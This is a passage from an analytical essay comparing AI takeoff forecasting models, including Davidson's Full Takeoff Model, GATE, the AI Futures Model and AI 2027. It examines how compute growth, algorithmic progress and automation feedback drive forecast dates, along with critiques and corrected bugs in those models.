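In the simple calculation, the rising share of chips covers one order of magnitude of the gap. Algorithms contribute just over one order of magnitude in eight years, so physical compute covers nearly three-quarters of the gap. The full model takes longer because it includes more bottlenecks, such as the delay between designing a better chip and producing it. The simulations have a shorter median partly because they exclude cases that imply AI should already have automated more than it had, which removes many of the widest gaps.

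Automation speeds up hardware and software research and raises economic output, which pays for more chips. If AI does half the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles research output. The tasks left to people still limit output, so Davidson's best guess is that even unlimited AI labour on the automated half could raise it only eightfold.

In the median simulation, hardware price-performance doubles every 3.1 years a decade before full automation and every 0.3 years one year before it. Over the same period, the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency falls from 2.9 years to 0.2 years. Few forecasts include such a sharp speedup in physical compute, and this one depends on AI improving chip design and production without long delays.

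Most takeoffs of less than a year come from plain scaling. If the gap is small and the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, a developer can cross most of the gap just by using more chips. Even so, the growth rates of spending are not among the seven parameters Davidson found most important for takeoff speed. The top two are the training requirement and the size of the gap.

In Davidson's simulations, the median date for full automation is 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that updating his model to reflect this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

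The running example gives a similar answer. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, that would equal about 1.2 × 10^29 effective FLOP. If effective compute then grew 13.5-fold a year, the largest run would reach Davidson's 20% level in early 2028 and his 100% level in the second half of 2031. This assumes that compute growth does not slow, that AI does not speed up progress, and that Davidson's very uncertain estimate of the requirement is correct.

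### A problem with the automation curve

A critic who examined the model's code found that changing the difficulty of the hardest tasks also changes the difficulty of the easiest. The code sets the compute needed to automate 5% and 10% of tasks below the 20% requirement by an amount that depends on the gap. Automating 5% of tasks takes about 27 times less compute than automating 20% when the gap is 10,000-fold, and about 316 times less when it is 10-million-fold.

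If a forecaster raises Davidson's estimate of the compute needed for the hardest tasks by a factor of 1,000 but leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, the easiest tasks then need about 12 times less compute to automate. As an unintended result, investors "wake up" roughly two and a half years earlier. When the critic rewrote the curve to keep the lower part fixed, the same change gave a takeoff of 11 years instead of 8.6.

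Davidson, who commented on a draft of the criticism, replied that if tasks lie close together above the 20% level, they probably lie close together below it too. This is a fair reason to link the two ranges in some way, but it does not support the specific link in the code. The code also makes the whole range below 20% half as wide as the gap above it, on a logarithmic scale, although Davidson had written that he expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the gap.

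The critic also disputed one of Davidson's main conclusions, that a slower takeoff brings full automation earlier if the final training requirement stays the same. In the model, a wider gap lets AI start helping with research sooner. But whatever makes the gap wide could also make AI less useful in research. When the critic widened the gap, strengthened the bottlenecks from human tasks and removed the option of substituting longer thinking for training, full automation came later. Davidson's conclusion therefore holds when only the gap changes, but not necessarily when other assumptions change with it.

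### GATE

*GATE* makes compute depend more on the economy than Davidson's model does. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investments, including AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner chooses the mix that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, so it spends more on compute when it expects AI to yield higher returns.

Three things slow the growth of compute. Chips wear out or become obsolete at about 30% a year. Hardware and software efficiency have upper limits, and progress slows as they approach them. Fast expansion also costs more per chip. With x for new chips per year as a fraction of the existing stock, the planner pays the normal price multiplied by

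((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

where a and χ set how quickly costs rise. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2, because chip factories take years to build and their suppliers cannot expand quickly. As an illustration, take a = 1 and χ = 3. Adding chips at a rate of 50% of the stock per year then costs 1.6 times the normal price, and adding them at 300% costs 7 times. Fast growth is always possible in the model, but at some point the planner would rather spend the money elsewhere.

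*GATE* also caps compute at about 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, based on a physical limit on the heat that computing can release. The cap is about 300 million times what the world's AI chips could do at the end of 2025, so it does not constrain compute growth over the next few years.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles effective compute at once, because a new algorithm works on all existing chips. Doubling hardware price-performance doubles only the flow of new computing power, and the stock takes years to catch up as people buy the new chips.

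The planner then divides effective compute between training and running AI. The model treats training as one continuous run that accumulates compute, instead of a series of separate runs. The difference matters little when compute grows fast. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, about 78% of the total so far comes from the latest year.

*GATE* converts the training total into a share of automated tasks, f:

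f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(E/E₀) / log(T/E₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks AI automates at the start, E₀ is the effective compute at which further automation begins, and T is the effective compute needed for full automation. If T is 10,000 times E₀ and AI automates 5% of tasks at the start, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about another 24% of tasks. Longer thinking can make up for some training. In the paper's example, using 100 times more compute to run a model improves its abilities as much as 10 times more training.

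The gap in this formula starts at today's level, whereas Davidson's starts when AI can do 20% of tasks. If the starting share of tasks were close to zero, only 3.2 of the 4 orders of magnitude in a 10,000-fold *GATE* gap would lie above the 20% level. At the running example's rate, effective compute would cross that part in 2.8 years, compared with 3.5 years for a Davidson gap of the same size. Copying a gap from one model into the other would therefore change the length of takeoff.

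*GATE* includes the direct effect, but it includes the research effect only indirectly because its research input is money. More compute automates more work, which raises output and leaves more money to invest in research. A shortage of chips for experiments has no separate effect on algorithms, so the model cannot represent a company with plenty of money and researchers but too little compute to test their ideas. *GATE* also leaves out the scale effect.

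Epoch AI calls the loop from investment to automation and back the core dynamic of *GATE*. The loop's speed depends heavily on the model's planner, who normally knows in advance how much compute each level of automation requires. Real investors don't know this, and an optional extension lets the planner learn it gradually, which should reduce investment and slow growth. With its median parameters, *GATE* reaches human-level AI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

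### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, first published in December 2025, represents a single leading AI company instead of the whole economy. Its developers set the paths of the company's compute and human workforce in advance, and events in the model don't affect either. AI Futures Project notes that growth in both slows over the projection period. Lifland's May 2025 forecast, described earlier, also shows growth in training compute falling sharply after 2027.

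The company divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Each part affects progress differently:

- Training compute, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, gives effective compute.
- Experiment compute lets the company test more ideas, with diminishing returns. Ten times more counts as about 4.5 times more.
- Compute for AI coders adds to the human coding workforce. Ten times more coding labour counts as about 3.2 times more, because parallel workers get in each other's way.

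Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. The model multiplies that number by "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The result goes into the idea-production law and raises algorithmic efficiency. AI's research taste improves with effective compute, so a larger training run helps research even if the company runs no extra experiments.

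This makes the research effect more detailed than in the other models. If AI does all the coding and the company gets ten times more compute, effective compute rises tenfold through the direct effect, and the number of experiments rises by a factor of 3.2 to 4.5. Before AI can do much coding, the increase in experiments is smaller because human programmers limit how many the company can run.

The fixed proportions are a simplification. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a reader asked why the company does not divide its compute optimally. A developer replied that "optimal" is hard to define. A company that wanted the best possible model by the end of the year should use all its compute for experiments at first and then switch entirely to training, which no real company does.

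### From time horizons to an automated coder

The first milestone in the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers. The model estimates the effective compute this requires from METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete, rather than by comparing AI with the brain.

The developers start from the trend in time horizons by release date. They use the model's estimates of past compute and algorithmic progress to convert each date into effective compute, then extend the relationship between effective compute and time horizon until it reaches the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need. The model uses time horizons only to set this endpoint. A separate S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The developers fit this curve to the endpoint and to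 their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

The extension depends strongly on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. If each doubling needs 10% less growth in effective compute than the one before, infinitely many doublings together need only ten times as much growth as the first. With Lifland's estimate of 5.5 months for the current doubling time, the horizon would become infinite in less than five years if effective compute kept growing steadily. The developers think something like this must eventually happen, because an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

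The required horizon is also uncertain. A commenter called both three years and 125 years complete overkill for the amount of automation the model needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, agreed about 125 years and uses a lower value than Lifland. Lifland has a reason for the higher value, but it is odd that two developers of the same model differ so much on what its main measurement means.

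### How much the compute path matters

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains why its main coding forecast is about five years later than the one from the same group's AI 2027 model. With Lifland's median parameters, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Smaller speedup from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
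| Slower growth in the company's compute and workforce | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as a research input | 1 year |

About two of the five years therefore come from the treatment of inputs, mainly compute. One year comes from slower growth in both compute and staff, and the other from accounting for research's need for experiments, which the older model left out.

The shape of the time-horizon trend matters more. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder is 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and 2034 if not. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the median is 2030 even if doublings don't get easier.

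The compute path also affects how long takeoff lasts after the first milestone, the Automated Coder. A commenter noticed that making time-horizon doublings harder lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4, even though time horizons are only supposed to affect the period before that milestone. A developer suspected that a later start puts takeoff into years when compute grows more slowly. He tested this by delaying the Automated Coder to about the same date in two ways, and takeoff took four years and two months both times. Part of the effect may come from the curve for coding automation, which rises less steeply when its endpoint is further away.

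If a company reaches the milestone during a period of rapid compute growth, the same growth helps it make further progress afterward. Early dates can therefore be linked to fast takeoffs even if AI is no easier to improve. Kokotajlo doubts the overall correlation, pointing out that a later takeoff would start with far more accumulated compute. The first methods to reach the milestone might use that compute inefficiently, so better algorithms could then bring very fast gains.

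Compute growth also makes very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. The older AI 2027 takeoff model assumed fixed compute, so its takeoffs were very fast if progress accelerated itself and very slow if it didn't. In the new model, research taste alone produces accelerating progress in 38% of simulations. In the others, the company can still reach superintelligence through compute growth. Even so, algorithms account for most of the progress towards human-level AI in most simulations.

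One commenter disputed that slower compute growth should bend the time-horizon trend, arguing that a straight line in calendar time would forecast better until AI greatly speeds up research. In the commenter's plot, semiconductor performance followed calendar time more closely than it followed cumulative investment. Someone replied that if a collapse in investment would break the trend, a moderate slowdown should at least bend it. Another commenter cited a comparison of 62 technologies in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The two predictors performed almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. It is therefore hard to tell from such evidence what happens when growth in an input such as compute slows.

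In January 2026, the developers corrected an error in their comparison with AI 2027, which moved the coding forecast back slightly and made takeoff a little slower. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tested whether so many parts were necessary. The simpler model leaves out time horizons and research taste. It treats research labour as L/(1 − f), where L is human labour and f is the automated share of research. When AI does 99% of the work, the same number of people count as 100 times as much labour.

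METR concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to such simplifications. In its sensitivity analysis, the predicted date depends most on how fast research gets harder and how quickly automation rises with effective compute, while the other parameters have modest effects. This suggests that the compute path is not the largest source of uncertainty. However, the analysis tested only moderate changes in each parameter, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

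### Crossing a 10,000-fold gap

Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude is a convenient way to compare the growth rates in these models. The crossing time is the size of the gap divided by the growth rate, with both in orders of magnitude:

| Growth rates | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, after spending slows | 0.25 | 16 |
| Full Takeoff Model, simple calculation | 0.5 on average | 8 |
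| Running example, algorithms only | 0.48 | 8.4 |
| Running example, compute only | 0.65 | 6.1 |
| Running example, both | 1.13 | 3.5 |
| Lifland's May 2025 compute path from 2026, with algorithms at 3× a year | 0.87 on average | 4.6 |

These figures use the growth rates behind each forecast and exclude feedback from automation. *GATE* is missing because its growth rate depends on how much the planner chooses to invest. The last row is not a result of the AI Futures Model, in which slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress.

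In the running example, compute growth alone crosses the gap in 6.1 years, and adding algorithmic progress shortens this by 2.6 years. If algorithmic progress is counted first, adding compute growth shortens the time by 4.8 years. The time saved depends on the order in which the factors are counted, as do absolute gains in effective compute, so compute's logarithmic share of 58% is the better measure of its contribution.

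The compute-only figure of 6.1 years also leaves out the scale and research effects. It is the time a developer would take to cross the gap by running today's algorithms on more chips, but no model discussed here predicts that algorithms would stay the same while compute grew 10,000-fold.

### What feedback from automation changes

Feedback shortens the crossing, but its effect on compute's share depends on whether AI speeds up chip production as well as algorithms. To see this, suppose the automated share of research rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap, and that people spread their work over whatever AI cannot yet do. Progress then runs twice as fast at 60% automation as at 20%, because half as many tasks remain. Starting from the running example's growth rates gives these results:

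| What automation speeds up | Years to cross | Compute's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 58% |
| Algorithms only | 2.3 | 37% |
| Algorithms and compute | 1.8 | 58% |
| Algorithms only, with compute fixed | 4.2 | 0% |

The calculation ignores diminishing returns and any shortage of experiments, so the real speedup would probably be smaller. It also lets progress become infinitely fast at the very end, but limiting the speedup to tenfold adds only about two weeks at most.

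Without feedback, compute growth shortens the crossing from 8.4 years to 3.5. If automation speeds up only algorithms, the same compute growth shortens it from 4.2 years to 2.3. The saving is 1.9 years instead of 4.8 because faster algorithmic progress leaves less time for chips to accumulate.

The AI Futures Model resembles the second row, because AI can speed up algorithms but not the supply of compute. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE are closer to the third, although delays in chip production keep hardware from responding as quickly as software. Which is more realistic depends largely on how long takeoff lasts. New chip factories take years to build, so if takeoff lasts one or two years, most of the compute would come from investments made before it began. If it lasts five or ten years, AI could help design the chips, build the factories and earn the money to pay for both. The AI Futures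 Model's developers accept this, and think that leaving it out makes their model underestimate the chance of a takeoff within ten years.

### The effects in each model

None of the four models represents the scale effect separately, although their rates of algorithmic progress may include some of it.

| | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of compute growth | Outside trends in spending and hardware | Spending, hardware research and AI automation | A planner's investment, with adjustment costs | A preset path that slows over time |
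| Effective compute determines | Whether transformative AI is possible | Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Share of labour tasks AI can do | Share of coding tasks AI can do, and its research taste |
| Direct effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale effect | No | No | No | No |
| Research effect | No | Yes, through experiments and AI workers | Indirectly, through research spending | Yes, through experiments, AI coders and research taste |
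| Automation speeds up algorithms | No | Yes | Yes, through research spending | Yes |
| Automation speeds up compute growth | No | Yes | Yes | No |

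## From growth rates to speedup multipliers

Forecasts often summarise the effect of automation as a progress multiplier, such as "AI makes research ten times faster". If the multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, overall progress speeds up by less, because AI research does not by itself make physical compute grow faster. Converting one multiplier into the other requires knowing what share of progress comes from compute, which is disputed.

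### From algorithmic to overall speedup

Let g_C and g_A be the logarithmic growth rates of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. Without AI help, effective compute grows at the rate g_C + g_A. If AI makes algorithmic progress m times faster and compute keeps growing as before, the rate becomes g_C + m × g_A. Dividing the second rate by the first gives

overall speedup = (g_C + m × g_A) / (g_C + g_A)

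In the running example, g_C is ln 4.5, or 1.50, and g_A is ln 3, or 1.10. With m = 10, the overall speedup is 12.5 / 2.6, or 4.8. If physical compute stops growing, g_C drops out of the numerator and the speedup is 4.2.

A speedup multiplier applies to the logarithmic growth rate. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, then at ten times the pace they would improve 3^10-fold in a year, or about 59,000-fold, not 30-fold.

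With s for compute's share of normal logarithmic growth, the formula becomes s + (1 − s) × m. The share makes a large difference to the result:

| Compute's share | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7× | 3.8× | 7.3× | 17.8× |
| 50% | 1.5× | 3.0× | 5.5× | 13.0× |
| 58% (running example) | 1.4× | 2.7× | 4.8× | 11.1× |
| 70% | 1.3× | 2.2× | 3.7× | 8.2× |

If compute stops growing, every figure in a row falls by compute growth's share of progress in that row. In the running example, compute growth adds 0.58 years of normal progress per calendar year at every value of m. That is 58% of all progress when m is 1, 12% when m is 10 and about 1% when m is 100.

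Steady compute growth puts no ceiling on the overall speedup, because compute and algorithms grow at the same time, not one after the other. Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest step of a process limits its overall speed, therefore doesn't apply. Under that law, if half of a job's time went on a step that nobody could speed up, doing the rest ten times faster would make the whole job only 1.8 times faster.

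The formula covers only the direct effect of compute growth. If compute stopped growing, the scale and research effects would weaken too, so m would probably fall. The figure of 4.2 is therefore too high for anyone who estimated m = 10 assuming that compute keeps growing.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions, about the chance of a threefold speedup before 2029. This meant effective compute growing as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters, though with samples this small the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion. Both groups thought that much faster growth in physical compute was unlikely. If physical compute growth does not speed up, the formula implies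 that, at the running example's rates, a threefold overall speedup requires algorithms to improve 5.7 times as fast as usual.

### The multipliers in AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario, uses a multiplier on algorithmic progress only. The multiplier compares two hypothetical versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research and one that does not. Neither may increase its compute by more than about 1%. If the company without AI help needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5. Both may still use AI in fixed roles, such as generating training data, so the multiplier excludes gains from that source.

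The forecast starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches a company's best programmer while working 30 times faster, with 30 copies for each human researcher. Later milestones add equally superhuman research skill, then research skill far beyond any human's, and finally superintelligence in every cognitive task. For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would take with fixed compute and no AI help. They then let the multiplier rise exponentially from its value at the start of the stage to its value at the end. If a stage takes H years for humans and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂, the calendar time is

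(H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

With their median inputs, this gives:

| Stage | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The 118 years of human work take about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's full simulation gives a median of about a year, with a very wide range.

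The multipliers rest mostly on judgement. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied guesses about separate benefits, such as running smaller experiments and catching bugs before they waste compute, got 5.8, and settled on 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They rejected that figure as too high and relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. The implausible result is a reason to doubt the superhuman coder multiplier too, since it came from the same method.

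The estimate of 24 starts from an earlier survey, which asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how fast progress would be if each employee had 30 AI copies working 30 times faster. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. To convert this from overall progress to algorithmic progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it, reasoning that about half of progress comes from training compute. They then multiplied by 2.5 because the AI researchers they were modeling would all be as good as a company's best.

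Doubling the overall speedup is a reasonable approximation when the speedup is high but not when it is low. Survey respondents were told to assume that compute would keep growing, so the formula gives an algorithmic multiplier of 9 for an overall speedup of 5, where doubling gives 10. For the respondent who expected an overall speedup of 1.5, the formula gives 2 and doubling gives 3. Compute's assumed share makes a larger difference. An overall speedup of 5 implies an algorithmic multiplier of 6.7 if that share is 30%, and 14 if it is 70%. After the further factor of 2.5, the estimate for a superhuman AI researcher would range from 17 to 36.

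Leaving out compute growth makes little difference to the later stages of this takeoff if human researchers alone could still improve algorithms threefold a year. At the running example's rate, compute growth would then supply 21% of overall progress with a multiplier of 5, and only 5% with a multiplier of 25. However, the long times the forecast gives for humans working alone suggest that unaided algorithmic progress would be much slower by then. Compute growth would then keep a larger share, because AI would be multiplying a slower rate of algorithmic progress.

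### The timelines simulation

AI 2027 includes a separate simulation of when the superhuman coder will arrive, which does allow for compute growth. It first estimates how many months of progress remain at the pace of 2024, for example by extending the trend in time horizons. Then it advances one day at a time, adding more than a day's progress whenever AI has made research faster than in 2024.

The code calculates the algorithmic speed, v, from the fraction z of the required progress that is complete:

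v = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^z

Here m₀ is the multiplier at the start, typically about 1.1, and m₁ is the multiplier at the superhuman coder. The code then averages this with a compute rate:

overall speed = (v + compute rate) / 2

Here, compute's share in the overall-speedup formula is 50%, and the compute rate is 1 while compute grows at its usual pace. When v reaches 5, for example, overall progress runs at 3 times the 2024 pace.

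The simulation also lets compute grow more slowly after a chosen date and halves the human contribution to algorithmic progress after another. Nobody knows how human and AI work would combine. Halving the human contribution would cut a speed of 4 to 2 if AI multiplies what people do, but only to 3.5 if AI adds to it. The code uses the geometric mean of the two results, about 2.6.

Suppose that a superhuman coder is 60 months away at the 2024 pace and would bring a multiplier of 5. If inputs keep growing normally, these assumptions lead to different arrival times:

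| Assumption | Months to superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| AI does not speed up research | 60 |
| The multiplier applies to all progress | 28 |
| Compute's share is 30% | 33 |
| Compute's share is 50%, as in the code | 37 |
| Compute's share is 70% | 43 |

Treating the algorithmic multiplier as an overall multiplier would bring the date forward by about nine months. Changing compute's share from 30% to 70% moves the date by about ten months.

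One reader of the code objected that it keeps compute growth constant while algorithmic progress accelerates, so algorithms eventually account for most of the forecast progress. At a multiplier of 5, they supply five-sixths of it. Another reader correctly replied that the underlying trend in time horizons already reflects growth in both factors. Removing the speedup from AI research moved the median date in one version from about the start of 2029 to March 2031, but the extrapolated trend still determined most of the waiting time.

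### The bug in the multiplier

A more damaging criticism concerned how v, the speed of progress, changes over time. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, ran the simulation backwards to compare it with the past. The simulation put v at about 0.6 in 2022, compared with about 1.1 at the start of the forecast. But one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster than it would have been without them.

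The mismatch arises because the equation multiplies v by a constant factor for each equal step of progress. At earlier levels of progress, v therefore falls below 1, which would mean AI slowed research down before it began to help. titotal calculated that if the same equation gave a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start, the multiplier at the superhuman coder would be only 1.17.

A better curve would apply the exponential growth only to the multiplier's gain above 1, so that when extrapolated backwards the multiplier would approach 1 without falling below it. Halfway through the required progress in the 60-month example, the original equation gives an algorithmic speed of 2.3, while this alternative gives 1.6. With the alternative, the superhuman coder would arrive after 43 months instead of 37.

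The forecasters accepted that the interpolation contained a bug. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), they report that fixing it made the median date about nine months later and the simulated past much more plausible. The fixes, together with changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

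They reject titotal's broader conclusion that the model was too poor to inform decisions, arguing that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. They may be right, but a shift of more than two years shows that the original dates needed a much wider margin of error than readers were likely to give them.

### When human progress slows

In an interview published in August 2026, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes a further mistake in the timelines simulation. He explains that the forecasters assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, it would also double the speed of software progress, which ignores diminishing returns. If AI doubles researchers' speed after the easiest improvements are gone, progress may be no faster than before.

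His extreme example is an AI that would make today's research a million times faster but arrives when algorithms are almost as efficient as they can ever be. Research would then be slow despite the multiplier, because humans alone would be making almost no progress.

The overall-speedup formula has the same weakness if g_A stays at its historical value. The multiplier should apply to the progress that humans would make at that time, not to the progress they made in the past. Suppose human-only growth in algorithmic efficiency has fallen to half its old logarithmic rate when AI brings a multiplier of 10. Compared with past progress, the overall speedup is

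(1.50 + 10 × 0.55) / 2.60 = 2.7

instead of 4.8. Compute growth supplies 21% of the total instead of 12%.

The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because it estimates human-only time separately for each stage, so the 95 years for the last stage already account for diminishing returns. Lifland's newer AI Futures Model also accounts for diminishing returns.

The multiplier is also becoming harder to measure. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview and worked at METR at the time, says METR could no longer properly measure how much AI speeds up programmers, because few of them were willing to work without it.

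### Years of progress in one year

Some forecasts express a speedup as the number of years of normal progress that fit into one calendar year. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use this measure in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* for the period after AI has fully automated AI research. Their simulations hold compute constant and model only software progress, which is initially 2 to 32 times faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

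To convert software progress into overall progress, they assume that compute and software each produced half of recent progress, so six years of software progress count as three years of overall progress. With this conversion, they estimate a 57% chance of at least three years of overall progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten.

If compute's share were different, the same software progress would count for more or less:

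| Compute's share of recent progress | Overall years from six software years | Software years needed for three overall years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 58% | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 10.0 |

If compute accounts for 70% of AI progress, fitting three years of overall progress into one would require ten years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 57% chance of six years of software progress and an 18% chance of twenty, so the chance of ten is somewhere in between, perhaps around 40%. Their main finding, that three years of progress in one is more likely than not, therefore depends on how progress is split between compute and software. If compute kept growing at its usual rate, it would add another 0.7 years of overall progress per calendar year with a 70% share, or 0.5 with an even split. This is why Davidson and Houlden call their assumption of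 constant compute conservative.

Their other figures give some support for an even split. They assume that training efficiency, including post-training improvements, doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, its share is 52%. But effective compute would then grow 18-fold a year, whereas they use a figure of about 10 elsewhere. They estimate that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and count this as 6 to 16 years of normal progress. At 18-fold a year, the same improvement would be only about 5 to 13 years of progress, which makes it harder to fit ten years of progress into one.

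Holding compute constant also affects how fast software improves. Davidson and Houlden capture this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software progress accelerates if r is above 1. Before considering compute, they estimate an r of about 4. They lower it to 3 because researchers would no longer get more compute for experiments, and then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that work only on larger hardware. The second reduction allows for the scale effect and is based on the slower efficiency growth that Hernandez and Brown found at fixed performance. A final reduction for software approaching its limits gives a median of 1.2.

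The reductions for compute are rough, but without them r would be far above 1 and acceleration would be very likely. Davidson and Houlden apply them and put the probability of acceleration at about 60%. A forecaster who adjusts only the conversion into overall years would miss this effect, which is much larger.

### What tenfold effective compute buys

A multiplier on effective compute still does not tell us how much more capable AI would become. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the benefit of each tenfold increase that comes from better algorithms, once AI can fully automate AI research. His guess is that a company could have all of the following at once:

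- 3 times as many copies of the AI
- copies that each work 1.25 times faster
- an increase in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations, measured by the spread of ability among human professionals

His median forecast is six orders of magnitude of progress in the first year after full automation. He equates this to about five years of progress at the normal rate, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year. If all of this progress came from algorithms that normally improve threefold a year, they would have to improve about 12.6 times faster than usual.

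Greenblatt starts with the equivalent of 20,000 AI researchers, each working at 50 times human speed and slightly less able than the best humans. After six orders of magnitude, there would be about 20 million, working at 200 times human speed. Their ability would be about six standard deviations above the top of the human range. For comparison, the best member of a profession of two million people is about five standard deviations above the median.

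The estimate of ability is the least certain part. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on exams designed for people. Each successive version of OpenAI's early reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics. Comparing brain size with intelligence in people suggests two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase, but the comparison is very indirect. All this evidence comes from within or near the human range, and Greenblatt extrapolates far beyond it.

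He also considers extrapolating from the progress AI makes just before full automation. If AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, five years of normal progress would cover another 2.5 such gaps. But AI may already be speeding up research during those years. If AI crosses the gap in one year while progress runs at three times its normal pace, the gap represents three years of normal progress, and five years would cover only 1.7 more gaps. Treating the gap as one year of normal progress would count the earlier speedup twice.

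Greenblatt's figures may not apply to a tenfold increase in physical compute, even though it also raises effective compute tenfold. Research produces many kinds of improvement, some of which make AI cheaper or faster without making it more capable. A company that pursues every kind can therefore gain copies, speed and ability together. Greenblatt thinks focusing entirely on ability would raise the gain in ability only slightly, from 1.2 to perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations. He expects extra chips to offer less of this benefit from combining improvements.

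The resulting model can also differ in how much compute it takes to run. If a developer uses ten times more training compute and increases parameters and data by about the same factor, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, and each copy takes about 3.2 times as much compute to run. With the same chips for running AI, the developer can run only about a third as many copies. If those chips also increase tenfold, it can run about 3.2 times as many. If a better training algorithm gives the same ability without a larger model, the number of copies doesn't change, and other research may reduce the compute needed to run each one.

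Some better algorithms may also bring abilities that no amount of extra compute could give the old ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to chess, where the best human player would not match the top chess programs even after billions of years of study.

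## Forecasts in which compute growth slows, stops or continues alone

The speedups in the previous section mostly compare steady growth in physical compute with none at all. Many forecasters expect something in between. Lifland, for example, forecast that growth in training compute would fall from 4.5 times a year to 1.55 times between 2028 and 2031. In the running example, overall progress would then run at anywhere from 59% to 29% of its former pace, depending on how much algorithms slow down too:

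| Assumption about algorithms | Algorithmic growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Pace compared with before | Years to cross a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They keep their old rate | 3.0× | 4.7× | 59% | 6.0 |
| Only the scale effect weakens | 2.0× | 3.0× | 43% | 8.3 |
| Research has less compute, but hiring continues | 1.6× | 2.5× | 36% | 9.9 |
| They slow in proportion to compute | 1.4× | 2.1× | 29% | 12.1 |

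Without the slowdown, the crossing takes 3.5 years. The first row includes only the direct effect. In the second, researchers keep inventing at the same rate, but known algorithms gain less because training runs grow more slowly (using the earlier exponent ratio of 1.4). The third omits the scale effect, and research depends on both experiment compute and staff. In the last row, compute is the only research input.

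The last two rows show long-run figures, which algorithmic progress would take years to reach. With compute as the only research input and a λ of 0.6 in the idea-production law, algorithms would still improve by a factor of 2.0 a year after one year of slower compute growth, and by a factor of 1.5 a year after four. Over those four years, overall progress would average about 40% of its old pace, compared with 29% in the long run.

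*Slowdown After 2028* predicts a similar change, with training compute growing 3 to 4 times more slowly after 2027–2029. If compute now grows 4.5 times a year, it would then grow about 1.5 to 1.65 times a year. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. This estimate is for physical compute, so better algorithms could still shorten the wait for any given capability.

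### A time horizon that follows compute

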